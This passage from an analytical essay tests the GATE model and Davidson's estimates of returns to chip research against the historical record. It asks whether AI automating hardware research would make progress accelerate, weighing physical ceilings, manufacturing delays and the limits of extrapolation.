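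Neither extreme value of r fits the historical record. If r were 0.5, the tenfold rise in FLOP/$ between 2008 and 2018 would have required cumulative research to grow more than 80-fold, but it grew only 1.7-fold. If r were 52, a 25% increase in cumulative research would improve FLOP/$ 100,000-fold, which is the entire improvement that *GATE* allows by default.

*GATE* cites 4.3 to 7.1 as Davidson's range for r and notes that the most reliable evidence concerns the ratio of lambda to phi. Choosing r and lambda first and calculating phi from them would represent the uncertainty better, because varying phi separately produces combinations that the history of chips rules out.

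Another problem is that *GATE*'s default values cut the returns Davidson measured by about two thirds. *GATE* multiplies lambda by 0.35, to allow for research labour growing more slowly than the money spent on it, which lowers lambda to 0.14. (This 0.35 is unrelated to the share of research that hardware supplies.) Because phi stays at 0.077, the r for spending is only 1.8. But Davidson's 5.2 already relates FLOP/$ to spending, so it didn't need this adjustment.

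With an r of 1.8, the simple loop would accelerate only if hardware supplied more than 55% of research input. *GATE* measures research input in money and does not track this share. In its model, better chips raise output in the wider economy, which funds more research.

### The chance of acceleration

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives a 65% chance that progress would accelerate if AI automated chip research and no other feedback loop operated, and about 75% if AI also automated software research. These numbers, which the essay calls very rough, leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

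A 65% chance that r is above 1 is surprisingly low given the companion essay's adjusted r of about 4. If 4 is the median and errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, a 35% chance that r is below 1 would require a typical error of a factor of about 37, far more than the spread of the historical estimates. The 65% figure makes more sense if it allows for limits arriving early or for the whole method being wrong.

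### How much room chips have left

A loop well above the threshold still stops accelerating near a physical limit. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm and about six in total. For the larger figure, it assumes that chips approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary, irreversible computation can use. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further improvement.

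*GATE* sets its default ceiling within the current paradigm at five orders of magnitude above the performance of NVIDIA's H100, plus or minus two. Most of the gap between five orders of magnitude and two comes from assumptions that have little to do with better transistors. *GATE* calculates the ceiling for 4-bit numbers but starts from the H100's speed at 16 bits, which adds a little over one order of magnitude. It also assumes that electricity becomes ten times cheaper, which adds another. Without these two assumptions, about three orders of magnitude remain.

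Chips could reach the limit of the current paradigm quickly. If r stays at 5.2, cumulative research has to grow only 2.4-fold to raise FLOP/$ by the two orders of magnitude left in that paradigm, and 14-fold to raise it by six. Ten years of the faster spending that Davidson expects would increase cumulative research 2.3-fold, almost enough to reach the current paradigm's limit even without any research by AI.

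*GATE* represents a ceiling by multiplying the growth rate by the fraction of the original orders of magnitude of improvement that remain. When chips are halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, growth is half what it would otherwise be. Adding this rule to the closed loop lets us calculate the loop's highest growth rate as a multiple of its starting rate.

| Share of input from hardware | Room left (orders of magnitude) | Peak growth, r = 4.3 | Peak growth, r = 7.1 |
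|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.6 times | 4.9 times |
| 1 | 6 | 1,400 times | 4,400 times |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.7 | 6 | 36 times | 110 times |
| 0.35 | 2 | Never speeds up | Never speeds up |
| 0.35 | 6 | 1.1 times | 2.3 times |

These figures again use a lambda of 1, and no factory could achieve the largest of them. In most rows, the room left matters much more than the choice of r. With a share of 0.35 and two orders of magnitude left, progress slows from the start even with an r of 7.1, because the approaching limit outweighs the feedback.

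Davidson did not investigate how long the current paradigm can continue. He thinks it's plausible but not obvious that a closer look at the technology would lower his forecast. Forethought's estimate of two orders of magnitude is a reason to think it would, unless a new paradigm arrives in time.

### Delays in making new chips

The closed-loop equation assumes that a better design improves every chip immediately. But companies have to adapt their factories and then manufacture the new chips, which Forethought expects to take many months. Building new factories takes years.

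Old chips also stay in use. *GATE* assumes that the stock of computing hardware loses about 30% of its capacity a year through failures and obsolescence. If spending is just enough to replace those losses with old chips, buying chips with twice the performance per dollar instead raises total computing power by about 26% in the first year. But better software can run on every existing chip immediately.

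Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such delays rule out infinite performance at a finite date, which the equation predicts for a loop above the threshold. If each trip around the loop takes a fixed minimum time, performance stays finite however large the improvement each time, but growth can still be faster than exponential.

For example, suppose r is 5.2, lambda is 1, hardware supplies all the research input, and cumulative research initially grows 5% a year. The continuous equation then gives infinite performance after 4.8 years. If new designs reach the whole stock of chips once a year, performance rises tenfold after five years, 42-fold after six and about 1,600-fold after seven, assuming it hits no physical limit. A one-year delay therefore postpones very fast progress by only a couple of years. Longer delays would matter more, especially if later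 improvements needed new factories.

### How far the record supports extrapolation

These forecasts require cumulative research to grow another 14-fold. That would be a large extrapolation, but smaller than the 44-fold growth between 1970 and 2018, when FLOP/$ rose by about 11 orders of magnitude.

Annual research spending never grew much faster than 10% a year in Davidson's series, but in a closed loop it could soon grow many times faster. A constant r is not enough to predict the immediate effect of such a sudden increase, which depends on lambda, because r describes the long-run relationship between research and performance.

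Davidson's model assumes that AI systems able to do all cognitive work would have a one-time productivity advantage of about 60-fold over human researchers, because they run faster, don't sleep and can all be copies of the best one. A 60-fold jump in effective research effort would make the growth rate of FLOP/$ jump 60-fold if lambda is 1 but only about fivefold if lambda is 0.4, and both results are compatible with the same r.

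The historical r comes from budgets that paid for both people and equipment. If AI increased the supply of ideas much faster than laboratories could test them, the additional effort would achieve less than the same growth in a normal research budget.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a mathematical reason for caution. Economists write the law of motion with powers of A because this form is convenient and flexible. A slightly different equation can fit similar growth but lead to a very different outcome later. The essay also says that a model can still be useful over a limited range, even if its prediction of infinite growth is wrong.

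The best argument for extrapolating is that r for price-performance stayed well above 1 through the end of Dennard scaling, the move to multicore and specialized chips, and the arrival of EUV. In Davidson's table it fell by about 40% after 2008, to 4.3. Two more falls of that size would leave it at 1.6, still above the 1.4 needed for acceleration when AI does all of the cognitive work. When AI does only half of the cognitive work, the threshold is 2.9, and one such fall, to 2.6, would stop the acceleration.

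This argument is weaker if something other than arithmetic limits AI. Memory bandwidth per dollar on NVIDIA's chips has an r of only 1.4, almost exactly the threshold for full automation, and transistor density at TSMC since 2020 has an r of about 1.6. AI systems that spend much of their time waiting for data would gain less from cheaper arithmetic than the FLOP/$ estimates imply. Even full automation of chip research might produce little or no acceleration for these systems.
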